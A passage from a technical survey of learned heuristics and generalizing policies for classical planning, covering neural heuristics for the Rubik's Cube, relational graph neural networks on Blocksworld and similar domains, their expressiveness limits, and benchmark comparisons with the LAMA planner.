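| 7 edges | 8.51 | 6.83 | 7.45 | 0.002% | 1.4% |

The network was more informative than the compressed table in all three cases. For the corners, searches using the network generated less than half as many nodes as searches using the compressed table. Futuhi and Sturtevant describe the corner network as a perfect copy, although the error rate they list would correspond to about 26 wrong entries out of 88 million. The method still requires building a table, because the network learns from the finished one. A new goal requires a new table and new training.

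### How much admissibility a network can offer

A few overestimates need not make solutions much longer. Futuhi and Sturtevant prove that if A* may reopen states, its solution exceeds the optimum by at most the largest overestimate on an optimal path. On the Cube with quarter turns, solution lengths for the same start differ by even numbers, so A* would still find an optimal solution if that largest overestimate were 1.

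Ruling out overestimates entirely requires checking every state, which is possible for a pattern database but not for the full Cube. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* tries to avoid overestimates by using samples instead. During training, its program subtracts a small amount from every target and penalizes overestimates a hundred times as heavily as underestimates. After training, it finds the largest amount by which an estimate exceeds the number of scrambling moves, using puzzles scrambled with up to ten moves, and subtracts that amount as a safety margin.

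This correction can be too small, although the paper presents it as cautious. Ten scrambling moves may leave a puzzle only four moves from the goal, and an estimate of 9 would then pass the check even though it is 5 too high. The paper's test on the 2 × 2 Cube has the same problem because it also falls back on the number of scrambling moves.

The 3 × 3 version of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours, has only 512 states, so the program could compare every estimate with the true distance. A network trained with an ordinary loss overestimated the distance for 13.5% of the states, and the new training method removed all the overestimates. The ordinary network had shown no overestimates in the paper's sampled test on the same puzzle, so finding none in a sample is weak evidence that a heuristic is admissible.

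The cautious network also guides the search less well. On the 2 × 2 Cube, it solved 58% of the instances within 1,000 nodes, compared with 74% for the ordinary network.

Both papers' experiments use one fixed goal per network. For networks that take the goal as input, Futuhi and Sturtevant prove what they describe as the first upper bound on the number of training instances needed for average training performance to reliably predict performance on new instances. If the goal can be any of n states, their measure of the network's complexity grows by a term proportional to W · log n, where W is the number of weights. Because this term depends on the logarithm of n, the number of instances required does not grow in proportion to the number of goals. For the Cube, the natural logarithm of n is only about 45. The result doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a network that does badly in training may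 do just as badly on new goals.

### One puzzle and one size

DeepCubeAg can solve the Cube for a new goal without further training, but it can't handle a different puzzle, because its input has a fixed number of positions, each with a fixed meaning. Even the 15-puzzle and the 24-puzzle, which have the same rules, need separate networks.

Khandelwal, Sheth and Agostinelli (2024) note in *Towards Learning Foundation Models for Heuristic Functions to Solve Pathfinding Problems* that DeepCubeA must be retrained from scratch after even a slight change to a puzzle's rules, such as its permitted moves. They tried to avoid this retraining for sliding-tile puzzles in which each cell has its own set of permitted moves, some of them diagonal. On 500 unseen versions of the 15-puzzle, their network's estimates accounted for 98% of the variation in true distances when the input listed the permitted moves,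 and 46% when it did not.

The program still had to train a separate network for each puzzle size. Similarly, a Blocksworld network of this form built for three blocks has no input for on(b4, b1) in either the state or the goal.

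## Networks that share weights across all instances of a domain

Every Blocksworld instance uses the same four predicates, however many blocks it has. Adding a fourth block only adds new facts, such as on(b4, b1). A network can therefore keep one small function for each predicate and apply it to every true fact with that predicate, so the same weights work for three blocks or three hundred. The goal is also a list of facts, and the network can process it in the same way.

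Toyer and colleagues introduced an early architecture of this kind, Action Schema Networks (ASNets), in 2018. An ASNet has a small module for every possible action and every possible fact of an instance, in alternating layers. The modules for unstack(b3, b2) and unstack(b2, b1) share their weights because both actions come from the same schema, so a program can build the network for a new instance without retraining. ASNets choose actions, whereas STRIPS-HGN (Shen, Trevizan and Thiébaux, 2020) estimates the remaining cost. It passes messages over the delete relaxation, in which each action links its preconditions to the facts it adds.

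Both designs list every possible action of the instance, and the list can be very long. Aichmüller and colleagues count more than 46 million possible actions in the initial state alone for one test instance of Childsnack, a domain about making sandwiches for children. The relational graph neural network (R-GNN) needs only the currently true facts and the goal. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, adapted it from a network for constraint problems.

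GOOSE (Chen, Thiébaux and Trevizan, 2024) turns the task description into a graph for a more standard graph network, and its developers also trained it across domains. The same group then tried replacing the neural network with Weisfeiler-Leman features, which count the patterns that a simple colouring procedure finds in the graph, and a classical learner, such as a support vector machine, that turns the counts into a heuristic value. Aichmüller and colleagues note that these features are closely related to what a graph network can compute, and that the resulting heuristic takes less computation to use.

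### From facts to a value

An R-GNN computes the value of a state for a goal as follows.

1. List the facts that are true in the state. Add the goal facts under separate goal predicates, so that the goal on(b1, b2) becomes on_G(b1, b2).
2. Give every object a vector x(o), for example 32 numbers, all of them 0.
3. For each fact p(o₁, …, oₘ) in the list, feed the vectors of its objects, in order, into the function for the predicate p. The function returns one message for each of these objects.
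4. For each object, combine the incoming messages, for example by taking the largest value in each position. An update function turns the result and the object's old vector into its new vector.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a fixed number of rounds, with the same functions each time.
6. Pass every final vector through a small network, add up the results, and let another small network turn the sum into the value.

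In symbols, with MLP standing for a small neural network,

messages from p(o₁, …, oₘ) = MLPₚ(x(o₁), …, x(oₘ));

new x(o) = MLP_U(x(o), maximum of the messages to o);

V(s, G) = MLP₂(sum of MLP₁(x(o)) over all objects o).

Training adjusts the weights inside these functions. None of them depends on the number of objects, and only true facts send messages. The separate goal predicates, which go back to a 2004 paper by Martín and Geffner, are necessary because on(b1, b2) means different things in the state and in the goal. *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that keeping the goal facts in the input lets a policy generalize to different goals as well as to different initial states and numbers of objects.

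(The 2021 version filled half of each starting vector with random numbers. Later versions start from zero, as the examples here do.)

### One round with three blocks

The three-block instance starts with b3 on b2 and b2 on b1. For the goal on(b1, b2), the input has five facts: on(b3, b2), on(b2, b1), clear(b3), ontable(b1) and on_G(b1, b2). Each fact sends one message to each of its objects, so there are eight messages in the first round. The table lists the messages each block receives for this goal and for two others. "Upper" and "lower" refer to x and y in on(x, y).

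| Block | From the state | Goal on(b1, b2) | Goal on(b2, b3) | Goal ontable(b3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b1 | on (lower), ontable | on_G (upper) | none | none |
| b2 | on (upper), on (lower) | on_G (lower) | on_G (upper) | none |
| b3 | on (upper), clear | none | on_G (lower) | ontable_G |

A new goal changes only the goal messages in the first round. From the second round on, it also changes the state messages, because the functions receive vectors that already depend on the goal. For the goal on(b1, b2), the function for on_G then receives a vector for b2 that reflects the block on top of it, so its message to b1 can indicate that b1's destination is covered.

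Later rounds carry information further. Suppose one number in each block's vector is the count of blocks above it. A clear block gets 0, and the function for the predicate "on" gives the lower block the upper block's count plus 1. Then b3 has 0 after the first round, b2 has 1 after the second, and b1 has 2 after the third.

Ståhlberg and colleagues worked out a formula for the true cost of a goal on(x, y) that uses such counts. If the hand is empty and the goal does not yet hold, the cost is

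2 × (blocks above x) + 2 × (blocks above y) + 2,

but if one of the two blocks lies above the other, the formula omits the count for the higher one, to avoid counting the same blocks twice. For on(b1, b2), this gives 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. For on(b2, b3), it gives 2 × 1 + 2 = 4. The goal messages determine which block's count matters.

They also checked whether a trained network contained these quantities by fitting a linear function from its last layers to the features in the formula. The total error on test states was 0.96 with the two counts as separate features and 0.23 with their sum as a single feature. The network had apparently learned the sum, which is all the formula requires.

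The number of message-passing rounds limits how far information can travel. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner used 30 rounds in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025, first published in 2023). In a domain that involves collecting rewards on a grid, their agent failed when the closest reward was too far away.

### Goals the weights have never seen

Changing the goal from on(b1, b2) to on(b2, b3) requires no new weights, because both goals use the function for on_G. Changing it to ontable(b3) uses the function for ontable_G. If no training goal contained ontable, that function was never used in training, so no example corrected its weights. The network will still return a number for the new goal, but there is no reason to expect it to be right. This is an inference from the architecture, not an experimental result. A similar problem arose when Aichmüller and colleagues moved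 a network to a harder level of PushWorld, a puzzle about pushing objects. They left out five of the 68 test instances because these required a predicate that never occurred in training.

The network needs no extra training to handle new object names, because its computation doesn't use names. If b1 and b3 trade places in the starting tower and the goal becomes on(b3, b2), the network computes the same value. A pattern database requires a separate renaming step to exploit this kind of symmetry.

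Drexler and colleagues use the same property to shrink training sets. In Gripper, a domain about carrying balls between two rooms, an instance with n balls has more than 2ⁿ reachable states, but only 6n of them differ in more than the names of balls and grippers. With ten balls, 60 states can therefore replace more than a thousand.

### Learning from optimal plans

The first R-GNNs learned from solved examples. Ståhlberg and colleagues took random walks through small instances and ran A* with h-max from each state they reached. They then trained the network to predict the exact distance to the goal for each state on the resulting optimal plans.

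A greedy policy that uses such a network must evaluate every successor of the current state. A network that estimates Q(s, a), the cost of a plan that starts with action a in state s, avoids this. In *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025) add to the input one object for each possible action and a fact that connects this object to the objects the action involves. For unstack(b3, b2) in the three-block instance, they add the object a1 and the fact unstack_A(a1, b3, b2). The network computes the action's value from the final vector of a1 and a summary of the whole state. One pass produces the values of all possible actions.

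In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) found that policies evaluating successors took 4 to 18 times as long on average as policies evaluating actions, depending on the architecture. But when they trained Q-values on optimal plans in the usual way, the resulting policies generalized poorly.

Suppose a training state s is six steps from the goal and the plan takes action a. The training loss penalizes only the difference between Q(s, a) and 6, so a network that outputs 6 for every action has no error. In the experiments, the R-GNN's estimates for the planner's actions were off by an average of only 0.54. But those estimates differed from the ones for other actions by an average of only 0.71, so the policy often chose almost at random.

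Müller and colleagues repaired this by adding a penalty for every other action b:

penalty = max(0, B − Q(s, b)), with B = h*(s) + 1.

In the example, every other action must now have a value of at least 7. This bound is wrong if another action is equally good, but the policy still picks an optimal action. A second version raises B further when LM-cut, the admissible heuristic based on landmarks, gives a higher bound, which it did for 17% of the other actions. With the first version, the average difference grew from 0.71 to 4.69. Blocksworld policies trained without the penalty failed beyond size 5, while those trained with it worked up to size 54 or 55.

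Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, had described a similar weakness in heuristics for states. If the training data contain only states on optimal plans, the error can be zero while a state off the plan has a lower estimate than any state on it, and the search goes astray. They propose training the network to rank the next state on the plan below all the other open states. For greedy best-first search, the loss for each such pair is

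log(1 + exp(h(on the plan) − h(off the plan))).

If a heuristic ranks states correctly for this search, so does any increasing transformation of it, which means more functions solve the training problem. However, the values no longer estimate a distance, and the value at the goal need not be 0.

State values seem to be less affected by this than Q-values, perhaps because a state off one plan often resembles a state on another, whereas the untrained Q-values have no examples. Both methods need a planner to solve the training instances optimally, which keeps those instances small.

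### Relabelling with parts of the goal

Hindsight relabelling needs no planner because the training examples come from the agent's own attempts. Ståhlberg and Geffner compare three ways to choose the substitute goal.

State relabelling uses the entire final state as the goal. If the original goal was to build a tower, the relabelled task can be harder, since every block on the table must also be in its place.

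Propositional relabelling keeps the largest part of the original goal that the agent achieved. If the goal is a tower of b1 on b2 on b3 on b4 and the agent has put b2 on b3 and b3 on b4, the new goal is those two facts. This does not help when the goal is a single fact, such as on(b1, b2), because it has no smaller part to keep.

Lifted relabelling replaces the names in the goal with variables, so on(b1, b2) becomes on(X, Y), where X and Y must differ. A trajectory that ends with b3 on b1 then counts as a success for the goal on(b3, b1). Because all blocks share the same weights, the network also learns about on(b1, b2) from it. For larger goals, the program keeps connected facts together. In the tower example, it may use on(X, Y) and on(Y, Z), but not two facts about four separate blocks, which could describe two unrelated piles.

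DeepCubeAg also trains on partial goals, but it deletes facts at random. The propositional and lifted methods produce goals with the same form as the ones the user cares about. They also make the training goals harder as the agent improves, because they always pick the largest part of the goal that the agent achieved. In tests with greedy policies, both methods solved about 80% of the instances, compared with 51% for state relabelling.

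Lifted relabelling helps most when the agent almost never reaches its goal by chance. In a maze where the shortest path took about 65 steps and each attempt could last 100, propositional relabelling found no successful trajectory in 120 hours of training. Lifted relabelling treated the agent's final position as the destination, and the resulting policy solved every test maze.

The choice of method also affects the untrained goal predicates. Propositional and lifted relabelling use only predicates from the original goals, so they would leave ontable_G untrained if the original goals contained only on. State relabelling would train it, though only as part of goals that specify everything. (This again follows from the method and has not come from a test.)

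Relabelling can also keep a policy from learning to avoid dead ends, which are states from which the goal cannot be reached. In Childsnack, an agent may use up the gluten-free ingredients before it has fed the children who need them. Because it has fed some of the other children, the program relabels the trajectory as a success, and nothing in the training data marks the mistake. In Delivery, a truck must take several packages to the same place, one at a time. Random behaviour sometimes delivers one package but almost never two, so the policies typically learned to deliver only one.

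### A search that trains its own heuristic

Aichmüller and colleagues replace the agent's trial and error with weighted A*. Their program starts with an untrained R-GNN and alternates between search and learning.

1. Choose a training instance and search for a plan for up to 60 seconds, using the current Q-values as the heuristic and w = 2.
2. Store the state-action pairs that the search tried. If it found a plan, also store how many steps remained from each pair on the plan.
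3. Update the network on stored pairs, and use it for the next search.

For an ordinary state-action pair, the target is 1 plus the lowest Q-value in the next state, as in value iteration. A pair that leads to a state with no possible actions gets a fixed high target. If the pair lies on a plan that the search found, the target cannot exceed the number of steps left in the plan. For example, if eight steps remain but the network's estimates give a target of 11, the program uses 8, because the goal is at most eight steps away.

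The program spends most of its time on instances where it finds a plan but expands more states than the plan contains. It rarely spends time on instances that it already solves without a wasted expansion, or on those it cannot yet solve. When Aichmüller and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, performance usually fell only moderately, and removing the limit from known plans hurt it most.

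Best-first search can back out of dead ends and handle the repeated deliveries that lifted relabelling could not. But the program learns nothing until at least one search succeeds. On the 24-puzzle, it did not find a plan for any training instance, so it had no examples to learn from. DeepCubeA avoids this problem by generating its training states backward from the goal.

### States the network cannot tell apart

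Even with perfect training data, a network fails if its architecture assigns the same value to two states that need different ones. Suppose the goal is on(b1, b2) and on(b3, b4). Both facts hold in one state, while in another b1 is on b4 and b3 is on b2. In both states, b2 and b4 are on the table.

In each of these states, b1 and b3 receive the same messages, because both are clear, both are on a block and both belong on a block. The same is true of b2 and b4. After every round, the upper blocks therefore share one vector and the lower blocks share another, so the network gives the same output for both states, although they are 0 and 6 actions from the goal. This problem does not arise with only one goal fact, because the goal messages distinguish one upper and one lower block from the others.

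*Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by replacing the single goal predicate with two, one for goal facts that are already true and one for those that are still false. A program can sort the goal facts this way before it calls the network, with almost no computation.

Other pairs are harder to separate. Logicians describe the limit with a colouring procedure, the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test (1-WL). It first colours the nodes of a graph by their labels. In each round, it gives two nodes different colours if their current colours differ or if their neighbours' colours do, counting repetitions. It stops when a round no longer splits any group of nodes with the same colour. Two graphs that end with different numbers of nodes in some colour have different structures, but the structures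 may also differ when the numbers agree.

A graph network does much the same with vectors in place of colours, so it cannot separate graphs that 1-WL cannot separate. Cai, Fürer and Immerman proved in 1992 that the test distinguishes exactly the graphs that a certain logic can distinguish. This logic, C₂, can say that at least i objects have some property, but its formulas may use only two variables, x and y. They can reuse a variable, so "x has two blocks above it" is still expressible:

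there is a y with on(y, x), and there is an x with on(x, y).

The second x is the block at the top. (For relational input, the R-GNN can be weaker than C₂. The four-block states differ in a way that two variables can express, since only one of them has an x and y with on_G(x, y) but not on(x, y).)

### Why Rovers and Satellite cause trouble

In Rovers, several vehicles collect samples, and each has its own map of where it can drive. Ståhlberg and colleagues showed in 2021 that finding the closest suitable rover requires three variables, one for the rover and two for the ends of a road. To isolate the cause, they designed a simpler domain, Vacuum, in which robots must clean one dirty spot.

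In a small example constructed to show the problem, robots r1 and r2 both start at A, and the dirty spot is D. Here are their maps in two instances.

| Instance | Moves open to r1 | Moves open to r2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solvable | A to M1, M1 to D | A to M2, M2 to D |
| Unsolvable | A to M1, M2 to D | A to M2, M1 to D |

In the solvable instance, either robot can drive to D and clean it, which takes three actions. In the unsolvable one, each robot gets stuck halfway, because only the other robot can use the next road. The messages are the same in both instances, because each robot has one road out of A and one road into D, and M1 and M2 each have one road in and one road out. To distinguish the instances, the network would have to check whether the same robot can use both roads at a halfway point, but r1 and r2 have the same vector, and so do M1 and M2.

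In tests on 20 Vacuum problems of each kind, the network found optimal plans for all 20 when the robots shared a map, but for only one when each robot had its own map. With separate maps and at most five robots, it found optimal plans for four. The failures therefore came from the separate maps rather than the number of robots. The networks' starting vectors were partly random, which could in principle have made identical objects distinguishable, but in practice this did not help enough.

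In Satellite, satellites carry instruments and must photograph particular targets in particular modes, such as infrared. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute the weak results of learned methods in both Satellite and Rovers to the limits of 1-WL. The 2021 network, however, solved all 20 of its Satellite problems optimally, probably because each had only one goal fact.

Suppose the goals are to photograph target d1 in mode m1 and target d2 in mode m2. One satellite has a calibrated instrument for m1, and another has one for m2. Two actions are enough if each satellite points at the target it should photograph, but the plan takes four if they point at each other's targets, because both must turn first. In either state, each satellite points at a target that needs a photograph and has an instrument for a mode that one of the goals requires. The links from target to mode to instrument to satellite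 and back to target form two short loops in the first state and one long loop in the second, which 1-WL cannot distinguish. With only one goal, the goal messages mark the target and the mode, so the network can trace the connection between them.

### More expressive networks

One remedy is to give vectors to groups of objects instead of single objects. A network with a vector for every triple can distinguish whatever three-variable logic can. Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues judge that this is enough for most planning benchmarks, but they add that such networks need a lot of data and are hard to train. The number of vectors also grows quickly with the number of objects. The largest Blocksworld instance in the benchmark that both Aichmüller papers use has 488 blocks, which makes about 238,000 ordered pairs and 116 million triples. Edge Transformers, which have the expressive power of three-variable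 logic, often did worse than less expressive networks that use less computation, even in domains that need this power.

Another approach keeps the R-GNN and adds pairs of objects to its input. This has produced general policies for some domains beyond C₂, but including every pair is impractical in large states.

In the lookahead paper, Aichmüller and colleagues combine the network with a small breadth-first search from the current state, which discards any state that contains no fact new to the search. The network then scores the remaining states, and the policy can jump several steps to the best one. In the solvable Vacuum instance, the search moves r1 to M1 and then to D, since each new position is a new fact. In the unsolvable instance, it never places a robot at D. The network does not have to trace the robot's own map because the search has already done so.

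The search can also be slow, because the number of states it keeps can grow with the number of possible facts. With 488 blocks, there are about 238,000 possible facts of the form on(x, y). The paper's faster version replaces all but one of a fact's objects with their types, so on(b1, b2) becomes "b1 is on some block" and "some block is on b2". It leaves facts that appear in the goal unchanged. The number of facts to track then grows in proportion to the number of objects, but the search may discard a state that it needs.

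### What is hard to compute

Vacuum is easy for an ordinary program, which can search each robot's map in turn, but the R-GNN fails there because it cannot express the answer. In Blocksworld with arbitrary goals, the difficulty is instead that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. A network with a fixed number of rounds should therefore not be expected to compute exact distances for all instances, even if it were given three variables.

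Good policies for Blocksworld can be simple if the plans need not be optimal. One puts every block on the table and then builds the towers from the bottom up. In *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022) point out that learning methods that aim for optimal values can fail to generalize in such domains, because optimality and generality conflict.

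Logistics has both difficulties. The R-GNN cannot determine whether a vehicle carrying a package is already in the package's destination city, because this takes three variables, and optimal planning in the domain is NP-hard. In their work on policy gradients, Ståhlberg and colleagues addressed these difficulties one at a time. The original policy solved 36% of the test instances. When they computed the missing fact and added it to each state, the policy solved 91%, but its plans were about 4.5 times as long as optimal ones. They then changed the training objective from finding the shortest plan to maximizing the chance of reaching the goal without entering a cycle. With both changes, the policy solved every instance, and its plans were only 11% longer than optimal.

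Spanner may be a milder case of the same conflict. An agent walks down a one-way corridor, collects spanners, and tightens nuts at the end. Picking up every spanner is wasteful but works for any number of nuts. Aichmüller and colleagues found training unstable in this domain and suspect that their method keeps undoing this strategy because it aims for optimal plans. In Sokoban, they do not expect any general policy to be perfect, so they use the network mainly to guide a search.

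## Measured transfer to new goals and larger problems

An R-GNN returns a value for any goal its domain allows, but the value may be good for only some of those goals. What a successful test proves depends on how the test goals differ from the training goals.

### Four ways for a goal to be new

A goal can be new to a network in at least four ways, shown here for Blocksworld.

| What is new | Goals in training | Goal in the test |
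| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | on(b1, b2) | on(b2, b3) |
| Number of facts | towers of 3 blocks | a tower of 300 blocks |
| Combination of predicates | some goals with only on, others with only ontable | on(b1, b2) and ontable(b2) |
| Predicate | only on | ontable(b3) |

New objects use only functions that were trained, but a new goal predicate uses an untrained one. More facts produce more messages, so the last layers have to summarize more than they did in training. A new combination produces messages that never occurred together in a training task.

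The standard benchmarks test goals with new objects and goals with more facts, usually both at once. A goal that arranges 29 blocks contains at most 28 facts of the form on(x, y), while one for 488 blocks can contain 487. Some test goals may also happen to combine kinds of facts that no training goal combined. In Satellite, a goal can include both photographs and the final direction of a satellite. The published results do not report such cases separately.

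No experiment that isolates new combinations or new goal predicates appears to have been published, though a small one would be easy to miss. Such an experiment would not be hard to run, because Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner already use two versions of Blocksworld in *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024). One version has single-tower goals and the other has multiple-tower goals, and each has its own training and test sets. Someone could train on one version and test on the other.

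Two earlier results come close. DeepCubeAg reached random sets of Rubik's Cube facts that had almost certainly never appeared together in training, but its training goals came from a similar random process on the same puzzle. State relabelling trains a network largely on goals that describe complete states, and Ståhlberg and Geffner tested such a network on ordinary partial goals. This mismatch may account for part of the network's low coverage, although complete states can also be harder to learn from.

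### The 2023 learning track

Many recent results use the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, the first such track since 2014. According to Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, the track was meant to evaluate systems that learn about a domain and then help a planner solve unseen tasks from it.

Seipp and Segovia-Aguas (2023) describe the setup in *IPC 2023*. Each of the ten domains has about 99 easy training instances and 90 test instances, split evenly among easy, medium and hard. Six are Blocksworld, Childsnack, Rovers, Satellite, Sokoban and Spanner. The others are Ferry, where a boat carries one car at a time; Miconic, where an elevator collects passengers; Floortile, where robots paint a floor and cannot drive over wet tiles; and Transport, where trucks of limited capacity deliver packages.

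In Blocksworld, the easy instances have 5 to 30 blocks, the medium ones 35 to 150 and the hard ones 160 to 500. The easy instances, a third of the test set, are about as large as those in training, so a system can reach 33% coverage without generalizing to larger problems. In the eight domains where Aichmüller and colleagues report size as a number of objects, the largest test instance has 13 to 58 times as many objects as the largest training instance. The competition's example plan for the largest Ferry instance has 3,895 steps, compared with at most 51 in training.

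The organizers also wrote down a simple strategy for nine of the domains. In Ferry, for example, the boat can deliver each car before fetching the next. A general policy therefore exists in these domains, and a learning system has to find it or something as good. Sokoban, the exception, has no known efficient strategy.

Entrants had 24 hours to learn each domain and 30 minutes per test instance, on one processor core. The score for each solved instance was the cost of a reference plan divided by the cost of the plan found, so the maximum total was about 900. The winner, which learned to leave out parts of a task that a plan probably would not need, scored 508.5. LAMA, run as a baseline outside the competition, scored 517.6. Muninn, an R-GNN entry by Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, scored 226.3, but it was designed for graphics processors and the organizers ran it without one.

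### Coverage in May 2026

The R-GNN of Aichmüller and colleagues, which learns from its own searches, does much better on the same test instances. They trained it on 70 instances per domain and used 30 more to choose the best of five training runs. The table compares its coverage, both as a greedy policy and inside weighted A*, with that of three other methods. Lifted relabelling also uses an R-GNN as a greedy policy. The figures for Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) features come from an earlier paper by Chen.

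| Domain | R-GNN, greedy | R-GNN, search | Lifted relabelling | WL features | LAMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 100% | 79% | 98% | 73% | 61% |
| Childsnack | 41% | 29% | 40% | 52% | 40% |
| Ferry | 87% | 77% | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| Floortile | 20% | 28% | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| Miconic | 100% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Rovers | 24% | 11% | 32% | 50% | 79% |
| Satellite | 61% | 33% | 56% | 57% | 100% |
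| Sokoban | 14% | 32% | 8% | 37% | 44% |
| Spanner | 100% | 27% | 97% | 71% | 33% |
| Transport | 73% | 57% | 96% | 56% | 77% |
| Average | 62% | 47% | 62% | 57% | 63% |

The Blocksworld result is the clearest case of transfer to larger goals. The network trained on instances with at most 29 blocks and solved every test instance, including one with 488 blocks, about 17 times as many. Its plans averaged 444 steps, and it chose every step without search.

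The greedy policy and LAMA have almost the same average coverage over the ten domains, but the policy does much better in Blocksworld and Spanner, while LAMA does much better in Sokoban and in the two domains affected by the 1-WL limit, Rovers and Satellite. Distincter, a system by Bai, Thiébaux and Trevizan, has the highest average coverage of the methods that Aichmüller and colleagues compare, at about 66%. It combines search guided by a learned heuristic with the removal of symmetric states.

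The 100% in Blocksworld is the selected run's result. The average over all five runs was 83%, with a standard deviation of 24 points. In Transport and Ferry, the selected network did worse than the average run, solving 73% of the test instances compared with 85% in Transport, and 87% compared with 92% in Ferry. Validation instances of about the same size as the training instances evidently do not show which network will perform best on much larger ones.

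Aichmüller and colleagues had this problem again on Ståhlberg and Geffner's benchmark, where they added some test instances to the set they used to choose a network. Their 93% coverage in Delivery, against 12% for lifted relabelling, may therefore be somewhat inflated, but selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Raising the size step by step

A single coverage figure for a test set of mixed sizes does not show the problem size at which a policy begins to fail, so Müller and colleagues also used a scaling test that Gros and colleagues published in 2025.

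1. Generate random instances with n objects and run the policy on them, with at most 100 + n steps each.
2. Continue until the estimated coverage for size n is precise enough, which here means a 10% confidence interval at 90% probability.
3. Increase n and repeat. Stop when coverage falls below 30% or n reaches 100. (In Visitall, where an agent must visit every cell of a grid, the limit is 1,000.)

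The table gives the largest problem size each R-GNN policy reached. One policy evaluates successor states, and the other uses action values trained with the simpler version of the penalty on untaken actions.

| Domain | Objects in training | State values | Action values with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 2–16 | 52 | 54 |
| Childsnack | 8–38 | 71 | 100 |
| Ferry | 3–25 | 100 | 100 |
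| Floortile | 7–18 | 8 | 60 |
| Gripper | 2–25 | 100 | 100 |
| Logistics | 6–40 | 47 | 100 |
| Rovers | 10–26 | 53 | 100 |
| Satellite | 5–31 | 50 | 100 |
| Transport | 6–38 | 72 | 100 |
| Visitall | 4–81 | 256 | 961 |

With the penalty, the policy reached the maximum size of 100 in all domains except Blocksworld and Floortile, so its real limit in the others may be higher. However, reaching size 100 requires only 30% coverage at that size. Müller and colleagues also sum the coverage over all sizes. In Childsnack, the sum is 93.0, which is perfect coverage if the test starts with 8 objects, as the training set does. If the tests in Rovers and Satellite also start at their training sets' smallest sizes, the average coverage is about 73% in Rovers and 72% in Satellite. The policy thus solves most randomly generated instances of moderate size in these two domains, despite the 1-WL limit.

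The competition's instances are harder. The Childsnack policy solved only 51% of its instances and the Rovers policy 37%. These instances can be more than ten times as large, and Müller and colleagues allowed one minute for each, whereas the scaling test had no time limit.

Generalizing to larger instances depends on an input format that can accommodate more objects. Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026) tested this in four domains in *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, using test instances larger than any in training. In Blocksworld, the training instances had 4 to 7 blocks and the test instances had 9 to 17. Their program predicts how a description of the state will change in the next step, then picks the legal successor whose description is closest to the prediction. The best version using WL features as the description solved 50% of the larger Blocksworld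 instances, while no version solved any using a vector that reserves fixed positions for particular objects.

Plansformer and PlanGPT, two transformer networks that write out a plan one action at a time, also solved none of the larger instances in any of the four domains, though Plansformer had trained only on Blocksworld. A third transformer, designed to treat object names as interchangeable, solved 13% of the larger instances in Blocksworld and 79% in Gripper. None of the learned methods worked on larger Logistics instances. The training sets were tiny, with nine instances in Blocksworld, so these results are weak evidence of what the same networks could learn from more data.

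### Why LAMA's figures differ between papers

On seven of the competition's domains, the better of Müller and colleagues' two penalty versions averaged 59.7% coverage, compared with 54.9% for LAMA-first, a version of LAMA that stops at its first plan. Both had one minute and 8 gigabytes of memory per instance, and no graphics processor. The policy was ahead in Blocksworld, Childsnack, Floortile and Transport, tied in Ferry, and behind in Rovers and Satellite.

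The choice of domains affects the comparison. Müller and colleagues left out Miconic and Spanner because every policy reached 100% immediately, and Sokoban because its generator rarely produced a solvable instance. Including Spanner would have widened the policy's lead over LAMA, which solves only a third of the Spanner instances, while including Sokoban would probably have narrowed it.

Aichmüller and colleagues report that LAMA averages 64.0% on the same seven domains, nine points higher than in the results of Müller and colleagues. Their own greedy policy averages 58.0%, close to the average of Müller and colleagues' policy, but it scores below LAMA, while Müller and colleagues' policy scored above it.

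The difference probably comes from the time limit. It cannot come from stopping at the first plan, because LAMA's later searches only improve a plan it has already found. Aichmüller and colleagues do not state LAMA's limits for these instances, but their figures fit the competition's 30 minutes. LAMA scored 87.3 in Satellite at the competition, and since a solved instance earns about one point at most, it must have solved nearly all 90. With a one-minute limit, it solved 77. A short limit tends to favour a greedy policy, because extra time lets a search continue but cannot help a policy that has already entered a dead end.

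Results also differ because papers use different instances of the same domain. Ståhlberg and Geffner's 100 Blocksworld tests have 20 to 50 blocks, and LAMA solved all of them. Its overall coverage on their benchmark was 81%, compared with 82% for the best relabelling method. They report that LAMA solved 24 of 100 Childsnack instances, with plans averaging 98.4 steps. Aichmüller and colleagues report the same average plan length for LAMA on the same data but list its coverage as 100%, so the 100% is probably an error.

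LAMA is also a complete planner, so Aichmüller and colleagues compared the heuristics alone by running the FF heuristic in their own weighted A*, with the same limit of 10,000 expansions or one hour. It solved an average of 39% of problems over the ten domains, against 47% for the learned heuristic. In Blocksworld, the FF heuristic solved 12% and the learned one 79%, but in Satellite the FF heuristic led by 67% to 33%. LAMA's average of 63% must depend a good deal on its landmarks, preferred actions and fast implementation.

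### From generated puzzles to hand-made ones

PushWorld tests transfer to puzzles that differ in structure as well as size. A generator produces the Level 0 puzzles, while people designed the Level 1 puzzles, which have larger and more varied shapes to push. Aichmüller and colleagues trained on Level 0 and tested on both levels without further training.

| Method | Level 0, solved of 200 | Level 1, solved of 63 |
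| --- | --- | --- |
| R-GNN, greedy | 93 | 5 |
| R-GNN, weighted A* | 200 | 48 |

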